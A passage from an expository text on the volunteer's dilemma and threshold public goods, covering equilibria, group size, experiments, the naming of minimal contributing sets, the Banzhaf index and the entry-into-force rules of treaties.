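In large groups, the equilibrium rate is so close to zero that almost any other influence on behaviour will raise it. *An Explanation of Anomalous Behavior in Models of Political Participation* (Goeree and Holt, 2005) assumes that people usually choose the option that pays more, but sometimes choose the other through error or for reasons an observer cannot see. It proves that with any amount of such noise, the chance that nobody volunteers falls towards zero as the group grows. If each of 100 people acts with a probability of 5%, for whatever reason, the chance that nobody does is 0.6%.

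Calling the behaviour noise describes it more than it explains it, and some of the volunteering is clearly deliberate. Bergstrom and colleagues gave 10 dollars to all but one member of a group. Any of the others could give up a small sum to help the unlucky member, and only the first to volunteer had to pay. Someone who merely wants the person to get help should wait to see whether another member volunteers. But when helping was anonymous, 22% of participants volunteered at the first possible moment when it cost 1 dollar, and 15% did when it cost 4 dollars. When the organisers promised to announce who had paid, the figures were 36% and 19%. Bergstrom and colleagues call these people "let-me-do-it" types. If 15% of the population are like this, a random group of ten has a 20% chance of containing none of them, and a group of 30 has a chance below 1%.

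Others may simply care about the rest of the group. Archetti extends the formula to animals that are related to each other, and the result also works for people who value another member's gain at a fraction $r$ of their own. The ratio $c/b$ in the formula becomes

$$\frac{c}{b\,[1 + r(n-1)]}$$

because a volunteer who turns out to be decisive now also counts the benefit to the $n-1$ others. With $c/b$ at 0.2 and $r$ at 0.1, the chance that nobody acts is 3% in a pair and rises to 9% in a group of six, but drops to under 2% in a group of 100. A little concern for others is therefore enough to reverse the effect of group size once the group is fairly large.

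Ambiguity aversion, a dislike of options whose probabilities are unknown, works in the same direction. A driver who calls about the signal gets a certain 8, while one who drives on gets 10 with an unknown probability. Suppose the driver thinks the chance that nobody else will call is between 10% and 30%. At 20%, the middle of that range, the two options are equally good. A driver who prepares for the worst case, 30%, should call.

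The workers' beliefs in Hillenbrand and colleagues' experiment don't neatly fit any of these explanations. On average, workers in teams of 300 put the chance that at least one colleague would volunteer at 71%, when it was practically 100%, so they greatly overestimated their chance of being decisive. But workers who were more confident that somebody else would volunteer were also more likely to volunteer themselves, whereas self-interested workers would have been less likely to. Hillenbrand and colleagues suggest that people who expect others to help do not want to look selfish, even to themselves. The purpose of the work also mattered. In a further experiment, the researchers told workers that volunteering had no importance beyond the money, and team size then had a significant effect.

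An adviser should therefore be careful about using the equilibrium as a forecast. It is a poor guide to large groups, especially if the task seems worthwhile in itself. It is a better guide to small ones, though people in them sometimes volunteer even less than it predicts.

### When some members can act more cheaply

When everyone knows everyone's costs, the mixed equilibrium has the member with the higher cost volunteer more often. Suppose one of two drivers has a phone within reach and can call at a cost of 2, while the other has to pull over, at a cost of 6. The repair is still worth 10 to each. The first driver is indifferent only if the second abstains with probability 0.2, and the second is indifferent only if the first abstains with probability 0.6. So the driver with the phone calls 40% of the time, and the other calls 80% of the time. Since the member with the lowest cost is the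 obvious person to act, this is a good reason to doubt that the mixed equilibrium describes people who know each other's circumstances. Archetti expects the member with the lowest cost to volunteer first.

More often, people know their own costs but not anyone else's. Hillenbrand and colleagues use a model by the sociologist Jeroen Weesie in which members act only if their cost is below some cut-off. At the cut-off, a member's cost divided by the benefit equals the chance that nobody else acts. If each member's cost is equally likely to be anything from zero to the full benefit, the cut-off in a pair is half the benefit, and nobody acts 25% of the time. In a group of ten, the cut-off falls to 18% of the benefit, but the chance that nobody acts also drops, to 14%. In a group of 100, that chance is about 3%, because somebody almost always has a very low cost.

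Other distributions of costs are less favourable to large groups. *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) shows that the chance of success can fall or rise as such a group grows, but the average benefit per member, after costs, always rises. In a very large group, every member does as well as a person who acts alone at the lowest possible cost.

The workplace experiment gives mixed evidence on who volunteers. Workers who had taken longer over the first batch of comments were no less likely to take on another, but those who had found the work tiring, dull, upsetting or unimportant were less likely to do so.

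### When volunteers share the cost

So far, every volunteer has done the whole job, even when others volunteered too. That suits a phone call, but people painting a community centre divide the work. *Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie and Franzen, 1998) analyses a version in which volunteers split a fixed amount of work equally. Members are more willing to act, since they will do less if others act too. But larger groups still fail more often than smaller ones, because each member is still tempted to leave the job to others.

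In some cases extra volunteers also reduce the total cost. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (Amir, Machowska and Tian, 2025) gives the examples of navies that patrol against pirates and employees who report wrongdoing, who are harder to punish when several come forward together. In the paper's model, the benefit is 1 and each of $m$ volunteers bears a cost of $c^m$. If $c$ is 0.2, the cost per volunteer is 0.2 for one volunteer, 0.04 for two and 0.008 for three.

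| Group size | Nobody acts: full cost each | Nobody acts: fixed cost split equally | Nobody acts: cost falls as $c^m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 1.2% | 0.23% |
| 10 | 17% | 5.7% | 0.11% |
| 100 | 20% | 6.9% | 0.04% |

In the last column, larger groups are more reliable. This depends on the cost being low to begin with. With $c$ at 0.5, the chance of failure rises from 11% in a pair to about 25% in a very large group. The savings in this model are also unusually steep, so an adviser should check how much a second volunteer would save before relying on the result.

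Weesie and Franzen tested equal cost sharing with a questionnaire that 465 students in Bern completed correctly. The benefit was 100 points, the cost was 40 or 80, and groups had two, four or eight members. Students volunteered more often when they could share the cost. In groups of eight with the higher cost, 15% volunteered without sharing and 29% with it. At those rates, such groups would succeed 73% of the time without sharing and 94% with it, compared with equilibrium predictions of 22% and 39%.

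### Why the same advice for everyone leaves a gap

Ten of the drivers might ask the same adviser whether to call. If the adviser truthfully tells each one that somebody else will almost certainly call, and all ten follow the advice, nobody calls. The forecast was true only as long as few people heard it. If the adviser tells all ten to call, nine calls are wasted.

The remaining option is to tell everyone to call with the same probability. In the symmetric equilibrium, each driver can expect to end up with 8, the same as by calling for certain, so the ten together expect 80. An adviser who wants the highest expected total would instead tell each driver to call with a probability of 35%. The chance that nobody calls is then 1.3%, and the expected total is about 92. But 3.5 drivers call on average, and a self-interested driver has a reason to ignore the advice, since at least one of the other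 nine will almost certainly call.

If exactly one driver calls, the total is 98. Giving every driver an identical instruction can't achieve this reliably, but a rule that picks out one person can, such as a rota or "whoever reaches the signal first". Following the rule is also in each driver's interest, because the chosen driver is decisive and gains 8 by calling, while any other driver who called would lose 2.

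The rule does not have to be perfectly reliable for this to hold. If the chosen driver might forget and nobody else would step in, a self-interested driver should make a second call only if the chance of forgetting is above 20%. A driver who counts the benefit to all ten should make the call if that chance is above 2%.

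## When several contributors are needed

A driver who expects nobody else to report a broken signal has a good reason to call. But when a good needs several contributors, expecting nobody else to contribute is a reason not to bother, because one contribution alone achieves nothing. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods*, analysed the general game with $n$ members, a threshold of $k$ contributors, a benefit $b$ and a cost $c$. Members decide without seeing what the others do.

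### Equilibria in which nobody leaves the choice to chance

When $k$ is 2 or more, nobody contributing is an equilibrium, since a lone contributor would lose $c$ and gain nothing. Exactly $k$ members contributing is also an equilibrium because, as with a single volunteer, each of the $k$ is decisive and nobody else is needed.

No other number of contributors is an equilibrium, because with between 1 and $k-1$, each contributes to a good that is not produced, and with more than $k$, each could stop without affecting the result. When $k$ equals $n$, the only equilibrium that produces the good is the one in which everyone contributes.

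The committee example, where three of five supporters had to attend, has ten possible trios and so ten equilibria in which the proposal passes. A project that needs 50 contributors out of 100 has about $10^{29}$ such equilibria. All are efficient, but strangers have no way to pick one, as in the volunteer's dilemma.

### When members contribute with the same probability

Suppose instead that every member contributes with the same probability $x$. A member is decisive if exactly $k-1$ of the other $n-1$ contribute, which has a probability of

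$$p = \binom{n-1}{k-1}x^{k-1}(1-x)^{n-k}$$

As in the volunteer's dilemma, contributing and abstaining must be worth the same in a symmetric mixed equilibrium, which here means $p = c/b$.

There are usually two values of $x$ that satisfy this condition, or none. If $x$ is 0, nobody contributes, and if $x$ is 1, everybody does. In both cases no single member can be decisive, so $p$ is zero. In between, $p$ rises to a single peak at $x = (k-1)/(n-1)$ and then falls. If $c/b$ is below the peak, $p$ equals it once on the way up and once on the way down. If $c/b$ is above the peak, $p$ never reaches it. (With $k = 1$, $p$ starts at 1 and only falls, which is why the volunteer's dilemma has just one such equilibrium.)

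In the committee, the peak is at $x = 50\%$, where $p$ is 0.375. Attending costs 4 and passing the proposal is worth 10, so $c/b$ is 0.4, slightly too high. No mixed equilibrium exists. If the trip cost only 3, there would be two:

| | Lower equilibrium | Higher equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that each supporter attends | 34% | 66% |
| Chance that the proposal passes | 22% | 78% |
| Average payoff per supporter | 1.1 | 5.9 |

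If exactly three supporters attended, the average payoff would be 8.2.

The lower equilibrium is unstable. If each supporter's probability of attending rises slightly above 34%, each one's chance of being decisive rises above 0.3, so attending becomes worthwhile and attendance climbs towards 66%. If the probability drops slightly below 34%, attendance falls to zero. An adviser should tell a self-interested supporter to attend if each of the others will attend with a probability between 34% and 66%.

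### The largest possible chance of being decisive

The height of the peak tells an adviser how favourable the case can be at best. Writing $s$ for $(k-1)/(n-1)$, it is approximately

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\, n\, s(1-s)}}$$

when $n$ and $k$ are both large and $k$ is not close to $n$. The benefit must therefore be at least about $2.5\sqrt{n\,s(1-s)}$ times the cost. For small thresholds in very large groups, the exact limit comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare independent events occur. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, give it as $(k-1)^{k-1}e^{-(k-1)}/(k-1)!$.

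| Contributors needed | Group size | Largest chance of being decisive | Benefit must be at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 0.375 | 2.7 times the cost |
| 50 | 100 | 0.080 | 12.5 times the cost |
| 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.0008 | 1,250 times the cost |
| 5 | very large | 0.195 | 5.1 times the cost |
| 50 | very large | 0.057 | 17.6 times the cost |

If $b$ is less than the value in the last column, a self-interested member who believes that the others choose independently, all with the same probability, should not contribute. The adviser does not need to know that probability. Uncertainty about it does not make contributing worthwhile either, because an average over several possible values of $x$ cannot exceed the peak.

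Even if $b$ is large enough, the adviser still needs a surprisingly precise forecast of what the others will do. Suppose a project needs 50 contributors out of 100 and $b$ is 20 times $c$. Contributing is worthwhile only if each of the others contributes with a probability between about 45% and 54%. If the adviser thinks that probability could equally well be anything from 30% to 70%, the average chance $p$ that a contribution is decisive is 1 in 40, half the 1 in 20 needed to make contributing worthwhile.

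There is also a limit on how many members can have a substantial chance of being decisive at the same time, a question that the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Rann Smorodinsky studied in 2000. A simple version follows from a fact about variance. Suppose members act independently, and member $i$ contributes with probability $x_i$ and is decisive with probability $p_i$. The group either succeeds or fails, so the variance of the outcome is at most 1/4. Each member's own choice accounts for $x_i(1-x_i)p_i^2$ of it, and these amounts cannot add up to more than the whole:

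$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i(1-x_i)\,p_i^2 \le \tfrac{1}{4}$$

If every member's probability of contributing is between 10% and 90%, then at most 277 members can have a 10% chance of being decisive, even in a group of a billion. The limit depends on this uncertainty about each member. If 500,000 particular people were certain to contribute to a project that needed exactly 500,000, each would be decisive. But if each of them independently had a 1% chance of forgetting, the total would almost certainly fall short by thousands, so none of them would have a realistic chance of being decisive.

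### What happens as the group grows

Whether larger groups do worse depends on whether the threshold grows with them. Nöldeke and Peña hold $k$ fixed at 2 or more and compare the higher mixed equilibrium across group sizes. They prove that as $n$ grows, each member contributes less often, the group succeeds less often, and the average payoff falls. For example, if the good needs five contributors and $b$ is 10 times $c$, the equilibrium condition gives these figures:

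| Group size | Chance that each member contributes | Average number of contributors | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 6.7 | 93% |
| 20 | 34% | 6.8 | 87% |
| 100 | 6.8% | 6.8 | 82% |
| very large | close to 0 | 6.8 | 81% |

A very large group still succeeds about four times in five. Palfrey and Rosenthal observed that mixed equilibria "disappear" as the number of players grows. With a fixed threshold, each member's probability of contributing does fall toward zero, but the group's probability of success need not.

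Success does collapse when the cost is higher. Nöldeke and Peña find that when six contributors are needed and $b$ is only 5 times $c$, the mixed equilibria exist in groups of up to 22. In a group of 23, the only symmetric equilibrium is for nobody to contribute. If the threshold is a fixed share of the group, success always collapses at some finite group size. When half the members must contribute and $b$ is 10 times $c$, this happens just above 64 members.

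These results assume that members are identical, know all the numbers and reach the better of the two mixed equilibria. In the lower one, the average payoff rises with group size, but that equilibrium is unstable, so it gives little reason for optimism about large groups.

### When members know only their own costs

In most real groups, contributing is harder for some people than for others. Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Organizing for Collective Action*, let each member's cost vary at random between zero and a maximum above $b$, and assume that members know only their own cost. They prove that the outcome in large groups depends on how fast $k$ grows compared with $n^{2/3}$. If $k$ grows more slowly, the probability of success in the best equilibrium approaches 1. If $k$ grows faster, nobody contributes once the group exceeds some finite size.

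The exponent comes from a short chain of reasoning:

1. A member contributes only if their cost is below $b$ times the chance of being decisive.
2. When $k$ is large but a small share of the group, that chance is at most about $0.4/\sqrt{k}$.
3. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and $C$, the expected number of contributors is therefore at most about $0.4\,n\,b/(C\sqrt{k})$.
4. The group needs roughly $k$ contributors, so $k^{3/2}$ can be no larger than about $0.4\,n\,b/C$, and $k$ can grow no faster than $n^{2/3}$.

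If a million members each gain 8 from a project and their costs of contributing are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the largest workable threshold by this reasoning is about 4,700. In the best equilibrium, the group succeeds about 98% of the time if it needs 1,000 contributors, 75% if it needs 4,000, and never if it needs 5,000. That last failure is very wasteful, because the project is worth 8 million to the group and 5,000 contributions would cost at most 50,000.

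The theorem depends on very few people having costs close to zero. With costs spread evenly, only one member in 1,000 has a cost below 0.01. If 1% of the million members enjoyed contributing and would do it regardless, there would be 10,000 contributors before anyone else decided. In the experiments with volunteers, about a fifth of members often came forward even in large groups, which suggests that an adviser should look for such people before applying the theorem.

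### How much an organisation helps

Battaglini and Palfrey also ask what an organisation could achieve without paying or compelling anyone. In the simple scheme they study, members say whether they are willing to act. If at least $k$ are willing, the organisation picks exactly $k$ of them at random; otherwise it calls on nobody. Those it picks know that $k-1$ others are also acting, so each is decisive and has a reason to go through with it.

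The scheme avoids wasted contributions and makes people more willing to volunteer. Members are still tempted to hold back, though, because an offer affects the outcome only if exactly $k-1$ others make one. In the limit of an infinitely large group, this scheme and any other that relies on honest reports and voluntary action fail under the same condition as an unorganised group.

Organising makes a large difference in groups of realistic size. In one of their examples, each member gains 0.8, costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the threshold is $0.2\,n^{0.85}$, or about 18 people in a group of 200 and 500 in a group of 10,000. Unorganised groups of 200 or more never succeed, while organised groups of over 10,000 still succeed more than 20% of the time. An adviser who knew only the limiting result would wrongly conclude that organising was pointless.

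The threshold's growth still matters when people have repeated opportunities to act. In Battaglini and Palfrey's *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers*, very large groups succeed almost at once or not at all, depending on how fast the threshold rises with $n$.

An older result seems even more pessimistic. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that as a group grows, the chance of providing a public good can fall to zero under even the best possible scheme, including one that moves money between members. The scheme must give members a reason to report their costs truthfully, and nobody may expect to be worse off than without the project. Battaglini and Palfrey point out that the result also assumes that the good would not be worth its cost if every member had the highest possible cost.

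Suppose half the members must contribute and the highest cost is 10. Under a random draft, a member with that cost has an expected cost of 5. If the good is worth 6 to each member, even this person gains by agreeing to the draft in advance, and the group can succeed every time. If it is worth 4, this person would refuse, and the pessimistic result applies. The draft also has to be binding. A member with a cost of 10 who is picked would rather not contribute and lose the 6, so a purely voluntary organisation can't use it.

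Bargaining runs into a similar difficulty. According to the Coase theorem, people who can negotiate and enforce agreements without cost will reach an efficient outcome. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, reply that people must first decide whether to take part. In their model, each person decides independently, and only those who take part then bargain. The results range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small transaction costs undermine the efficient equilibrium. According to Healy's (2007) summary, an efficient outcome in the mixed equilibrium becomes less likely as the group grows.

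The laboratory experiment in *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* (2016) confirmed that such groups fall short of full efficiency. But they did better than Dixit and Olson's model predicts, particularly when there were more players. The theory of voluntary participation, like that of the volunteer's dilemma, therefore seems to exaggerate how badly larger groups do. Letting the players talk beforehand did little to help them coordinate.

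### How often groups reach a threshold in experiments

Groups in threshold experiments typically succeed about 40 to 60% of the time, according to *Does the Endowment of Contributors Make a Difference in Threshold Public Games?* (Alberti and Cartwright, 2010). The figure comes from *Step Returns in Threshold Public Goods* (Croson and Marks, 2000), which combined the results of earlier experiments with those of a new one. An adviser should not use it as a forecast for a large group, because most of these experiments involve a handful of people who play the same game many times, and many return contributions when the group falls short.

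Croson and Marks measure the stakes by the step return, the value of the good to the whole group divided by the total contribution needed to provide it. In the original committee example this is 50 divided by 12, or about 4.2. Groups succeeded significantly more often when the step return was higher, and significantly less often when they were larger or when members could only give all or nothing, as in Palfrey and Rosenthal's game.

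Most later work agrees that groups succeed more often when the stakes are higher. In *Voting and Equilibrium Selection in Threshold Public Goods Games*, Feige (2016) reviews this research and cites a 1998 experiment by Cadsby and Maynes, without refunds, in which success rose steadily as the good became more valuable. A 2010 experiment by Czap and colleagues is an exception. They raised both the threshold and the value, and the step return went up overall. People contributed more, but groups succeeded less often. A better ratio of benefit to cost may not help if the threshold also rises.

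The step return also doesn't reflect how group size affects a member's chance of being decisive. Suppose half the members must contribute and $b$ is 3 times $c$. The step return is 6 in both a group of four and a group of 100. But a member's chance of being decisive can be as high as 0.44 in the group of four, which is enough to make contributing worthwhile, while in the group of 100 it cannot exceed 0.08, which is too low.

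The evidence on group size is mixed because experimenters have changed different things along with it. Feltovich and Grossman (2015), whose work Feige also reviews, compared groups of two to 15 people, keeping the step return constant, and found that larger groups succeeded less often. In their game a group succeeded only if everybody contributed, so nobody could free ride. Presumably the risk that somebody else wouldn't contribute discouraged people.

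Offerman and colleagues (1996) instead kept the threshold fixed and compared groups of five and seven. The groups of seven succeeded more often, the opposite of what Nöldeke and Peña's theorem predicts for the better mixed equilibrium. Groups of volunteers deviate from theory in the same direction. If people do not cut back on contributing as much as the equilibrium requires, extra members make a fixed threshold easier to reach.

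A simple model by Feige (2015), in *Success rates in simplified threshold public goods games*, reproduces the difficulty of getting everybody to contribute. Players choose between contributing an equal share of the threshold and contributing nothing. With a step return of $R$ and no refunds, a player should contribute only if the chance that all $n-1$ others do is above $1/R$, so each of them has to be reliable with a probability of more than $(1/R)^{1/(n-1)}$. Feige takes the remaining part of the range,

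$$1 - \left(\frac{1}{R}\right)^{\frac{1}{n-1}}$$

as the probability that the group settles on contributing. When $R$ is 4, this is 75% for a pair, 29% for a group of five and 1.4% for a group of 100. The model gives the right direction for both the step return and group size. But it assumes that every member must pay a share, so it has little to say about groups that can afford some free riders.

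Alberti and Cartwright's own experiment bears more directly on what people do when their contribution is critical. They had 120 students play 25 rounds in groups of five, with refunds if the group missed the threshold, and varied how much money each student had. Groups did best when students had so little that nearly everyone had to give most of it, or so much that the threshold was easy to reach. They did worst in between, when reaching the threshold took a substantial sacrifice but no single person was critical. The refunds probably mattered, because a student who gave everything to a failed project got it back. Alberti and Cartwright note that without refunds, needing everyone to contribute resembles games in which groups usually fail to coordinate.

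Almost nobody has run such an experiment with a large group. In a classroom game that Feige describes, 47 of 100 students contributed to a project that needed 40, even though 60 of the 100 had nothing to gain from it. The game used only one group and offered refunds, so it is weak evidence about groups whose members can lose their contributions.

### Whether a threshold rescues contribution in a large group

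A threshold alone seldom gives self-interested people who act independently enough reason to contribute. It does help when only a few contributors are needed. If a group of any size needs five, its members may have reason to contribute when each of them values the good at more than about five times the cost of contributing, whereas in a linear game they never do. But if the threshold is a fixed share of the members, the benefit to each must grow with the square root of the group's size. In a group of a million, each member would have to value the good at 1,250 times the cost of contributing, and few goods are worth that much.

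Concern for others makes a much bigger difference. As with a single volunteer, someone who values another member's gain at a fraction $r$ of their own should replace $b$ with $b[1 + r(n-1)]$. When the project needs 50 contributors out of 100 and $r$ is 0.1, the smallest benefit that can justify contributing drops from 12.5 times the cost to 1.15 times. It is still only 3.7 times the cost when the adviser can say only that the others' probability of contributing is between 30% and 70%. Contributing is easier to justify in larger groups, because the total benefit grows in proportion to $n$ while the largest possible chance of being decisive falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

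This assumes some chance of reaching the threshold. If everyone expects nobody else to contribute, even members who care deeply about each other have no reason to contribute, because a lone contribution would help no one.

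## Naming the people who must contribute

A group can remove much of this uncertainty by agreeing in advance on who will contribute. *The Minimal Contributing Set as a Solution to Public Goods Problems* (van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes, 1983) reports experiments in which each member of a small group privately chose whether to give up a fixed sum of money, and everyone received a payment if at least a set number did so. Groups that could talk beforehand decided on their own to name exactly as many contributors as were required. Van de Kragt and colleagues call these contributors a minimal contributing set. The set is just large enough to reach the threshold, so the good is not provided if any member drops out.

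Every group that named its contributors obtained the good, with almost no wasted contributions. Of the groups that could not talk, 35% fell short, and slightly over half of the successful ones had more contributors than they needed. Fewer than a third of these groups therefore had exactly as many contributors as they needed.

The groups that named people were also the ones that could talk, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of naming. Talking can increase contributions even when there is no threshold. In a 1977 experiment by Dawes and two other colleagues, in which nobody could be decisive, 72% of people contributed after discussing the decision, compared with 31% of those who could not talk or had discussed something irrelevant. Van de Kragt and colleagues still think naming works mainly because each person in the set is decisive, knows it, and can expect the others to see their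 own position the same way. They also report that people in groups with a named set felt less at risk and less torn about what they ought to do.

### How naming changes the calculation

Suppose seven farms share a ditch that three people can clear in a morning. A clear ditch is worth 10 to each farm, and the morning's work costs 5. A self-interested farmer should go only if the chance that exactly two others go is above 50%. If the others all go with the same probability, that chance never exceeds 33%, so an adviser would have to tell every farmer to stay home.

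Suppose the farmers name three people to go. If the others keep to the plan, each named farmer gets 5 by going and nothing by staying away. Each of the other four gets 10 by staying away and would get only 5 by going. Together the seven gain 55, compared with 35 if they all went.

Real people are less predictable. Rapoport's *Provision of Public Goods and the MCS Experimental Paradigm* (1985) works out the best choice for a member under several assumptions about the others. They might all contribute with the same probability, have different probabilities that the member knows only roughly, or fall into subgroups with a different probability for each. Naming people creates such subgroups. If each named farmer goes with a probability of 95% and each of the rest with 5%, a named farmer has a 75% chance of being decisive and an unnamed one has a 12% chance, so both have good reason to follow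 the plan.

An honest adviser can therefore tell each of the three that the job will probably fail without them, but it would be false to tell all seven the same thing.

### Choosing the contributors

The procedure is short:

1. Find out how many contributors the good needs.
2. Exclude anyone who would lose by contributing even when decisive.
3. Choose exactly the required number from the rest.
4. Tell the whole group who they are.

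The last step matters because each person named needs to know that the others have been told too, and everyone else needs to know that nobody is counting on them.

The best way to choose whom to name depends on how much the members' costs differ. Suppose the seven farmers' costs are 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 12. The farmer with a cost of 12 would rather leave the ditch blocked than clear it, so naming that person would probably make the plan fail.

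| How the group chooses three people | Average total cost | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| By lot among all seven | 17.1 | May pick the farmer who would lose |
| By lot among the six who gain | 14 | Ignores differences in cost |
| By rotation among the six | 14 | Needs a job that recurs |
| The three with the lowest costs | 9 | Rewards people who exaggerate their costs |

Capacity sometimes determines who must contribute, for instance if only one farmer owns a digger. When members know only their own costs of contributing, the group can draw lots among volunteers. Battaglini and Palfrey study such a scheme and prove that in large groups it is close to the best that any purely voluntary organisation can do.

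There are 35 possible trios, and each farmer would prefer one of the 20 that leave them out. Drawing lots is useful here because the farmers can agree to it before anyone knows who will be chosen. A farmer whose cost is below 10 is also better off being chosen than arguing until it is too late to clear the ditch.

Even so, the burden is unequal. With equal costs of 5, the named farmers end up with half as much as the others. If each unnamed farmer paid about 2.14 to compensate them, everyone would end up with 7.86, but somebody would have to collect the money, and each unnamed farmer has a reason not to pay.

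How a group reaches its terms can matter as much as what the terms are. In *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm ran an experiment with voluntary coalitions. Contrary to theory, asking less of members did not attract more of them. But groups did substantially better when each member could propose a minimum contribution and the lowest proposal became binding. These coalitions were not minimal contributing sets, so the result is only indirect evidence for letting the people who must contribute help decide how much they give.

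### When a named person may not turn up

If the three named farmers are each 95% reliable and nobody else helps, they clear the ditch 86% of the time. Naming a fourth raises the figure to nearly 99%. This is worthwhile for the group, since it adds about 9 to the expected benefit and less than 5 to the cost.

But naming a fourth farmer also removes each farmer's selfish reason to go. With four named, a farmer is decisive only if exactly one of the other three fails to appear. The chance of that is about 14%, far below the 50% that a self-interested farmer needs. The plan still works if the farmers value one another's gains at nearly half their own. Otherwise, if there is time, it is better to name a reserve who goes only after somebody fails to turn up.

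Larger sets need more reliable people, since everyone in the set has to contribute. If contributing costs half the benefit and unnamed members don't help, each named person must be at least 71% reliable in a set of three, 93% in a set of ten and 98.6% in a set of 50. Van de Kragt and colleagues also expect unreasonable members to be a bigger problem in larger groups, but they argue that groups can adapt to make it less serious.

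### Actors of unequal weight

When some actors contribute more than others, counting contributors isn't enough to identify who is decisive. Suppose firms A, B, C and D take 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the catch from a fishery, and the stock will recover if firms with at least 60% of the catch hold back. The minimal contributing sets are A and B; A and C; and B, C and D.

In 1965 the lawyer John Banzhaf proposed a way to measure each actor's importance in votes where some members have more weight than others. For each actor, he counted the combinations of the others in which that actor's choice changes the result. With four firms, there are eight combinations of the other three to check, including the one in which none of them holds back.

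| Firm | Share of catch | Decisive when these others, and only these, hold back | Count | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | B; C; B and C; B and D; C and D | 5 | 42% |
| B | 30% | A; A and D; C and D | 3 | 25% |
| C | 20% | A; A and D; B and D | 3 | 25% |
| D | 10% | B and C | 1 | 8% |

The index divides each firm's count by the total of 12. Firm C takes two-thirds as much fish as B but is decisive just as often, so an adviser who went by market share would underestimate C.

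The count treats every combination as equally likely, which assumes that each of the others has a 50% chance of holding back. A is then decisive five times in eight, or 63% of the time. If each of the others is 90% likely to hold back, A's chance of being decisive falls to 26%. An adviser who has a forecast should therefore weight the combinations by their probabilities.

Counting the combinations in which an actor is decisive can also fail to reveal a veto. If fishers with 70% of the catch must hold back, instead of 60%, A is still decisive in five combinations, but B, C and D can no longer save the stock without A. An adviser should therefore also check whether any actor belongs to every minimal contributing set.

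### Requiring everyone to contribute

A group could also make everybody's contribution necessary, even if the job needs fewer people. Bolle (2014) argues in *On a Class of Threshold Public Goods Games* that this is often better than a lower threshold. In Bolle's example, the good is worth 2.8 to each of six members and contributing costs 1. The table shows the best equilibrium in which all members follow the same strategy.

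| Contributors required | Chance that each contributes | Chance of success | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 71% | 1.80 |
| 2 | 30% | 59% | 1.34 |
| 3 or 4 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 5 | 88% | 85% | 1.49 |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 1.80 |

(Bolle gives payoffs of 1.48 and 1.73 for thresholds of two and five, but the paper's own formula gives the lower figures here.)

In a mixed equilibrium, members earn no more than they would by contributing for certain, which is at most $b - c$. When everyone has to contribute and does, each member earns exactly $b - c$. The extra contributions are wasteful, but failed attempts at free riding waste at least as much.

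This compares unanimity with a group that leaves everything to chance. If the good needs two contributors and the group names them, the average payoff is 2.47, well above 1.80. Requiring everyone to contribute is therefore mainly useful to groups that can set a rule but can't agree on whom to name.

Naming the people who must contribute also depends on everyone trusting everyone else. *Not efficient but payoff dominant* (Bolle and Spiller, 2016) tested all four possible thresholds in groups of four. Contributing cost 40% of the benefit, and players had new partners every round.

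| Contributors required | Average share who contributed | Estimated chance of success | Estimated net gain, as a share of the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 83% | 69% |
| 2 | 53% | 72% | 51% |
| 3 | 62% | 51% | 26% |
| 4 | 78% | 36% | 5% |

The last two columns are calculated from the contribution rates, assuming players chose independently. People contributed most often when all four were needed, but a single refusal then wasted everyone else's money. In the second half of the sessions, the contribution rate with a threshold of four rose to 90%. At that rate, groups would succeed 66% of the time and keep 30% of the benefit after costs, which is still only half of what Bolle's theory predicts.

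Players were also more likely to contribute if they had been decisive in the previous round, even though their partners had changed. That fits van de Kragt and colleagues' view that being decisive motivates people.

### Refusing, or demanding a price

Under unanimity, any member can also hold up the project. Suppose clearing the ditch takes all seven farmers. Each gains 5 if they all go, so a farmer who refuses deprives the other six of 30 in total and could demand almost that much for agreeing. Olson objects to unanimous pledges because everyone will wait to be bribed. If each of the seven asks for even 6, their demands total 42, but the whole project yields only 35.

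When the job needs only three farmers, a named farmer who demands a payment has much less leverage. Any of the other four could step in and still gain 5, so the group has no reason to pay. Each of the three is decisive under the plan but can be replaced. Naming a minimal set while keeping substitutes available therefore gives people a reason to contribute without giving them much power to extort the others.

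Bolle's model seems to suggest the opposite, because its irreplaceable players are in a weak position. If such a player abstains, the good fails and the player gets nothing, and in a mixed equilibrium the expected payoff from contributing is no higher. But the players in this model choose simultaneously and cannot bargain. An irreplaceable member who can negotiate before committing is in a far stronger position than one who must contribute before knowing whether the others will.

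### When treaties take effect

Treaties often create a threshold by taking effect only after enough countries have ratified them. The benefits of cutting greenhouse gas emissions grow fairly smoothly as emissions fall, but such a rule can still make one country's ratification decisive.

| Treaty | Condition for taking effect | Who could block it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | Ratification by 44 named states | Any of the 44 |
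| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | 55 countries, including industrialised ones with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | Russia, once the United States had stayed out |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controls | Any country with more than a third |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | 55 countries with 55% of global greenhouse gas emissions | Nobody |

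The test ban treaty shows the danger of requiring every named state to ratify. Its 44 named states are those that took part in the 1996 negotiations and had nuclear reactors, and it has never entered into force. After Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, nine of the 44 were missing, including the United States, China and India. Even if each state had independently been 98% likely to ratify, the chance of getting all 44 would have been only 41%. If the treaty had allowed four absences, its chance of entering into force would have been above 99%, but each state would have had less reason to ratify.

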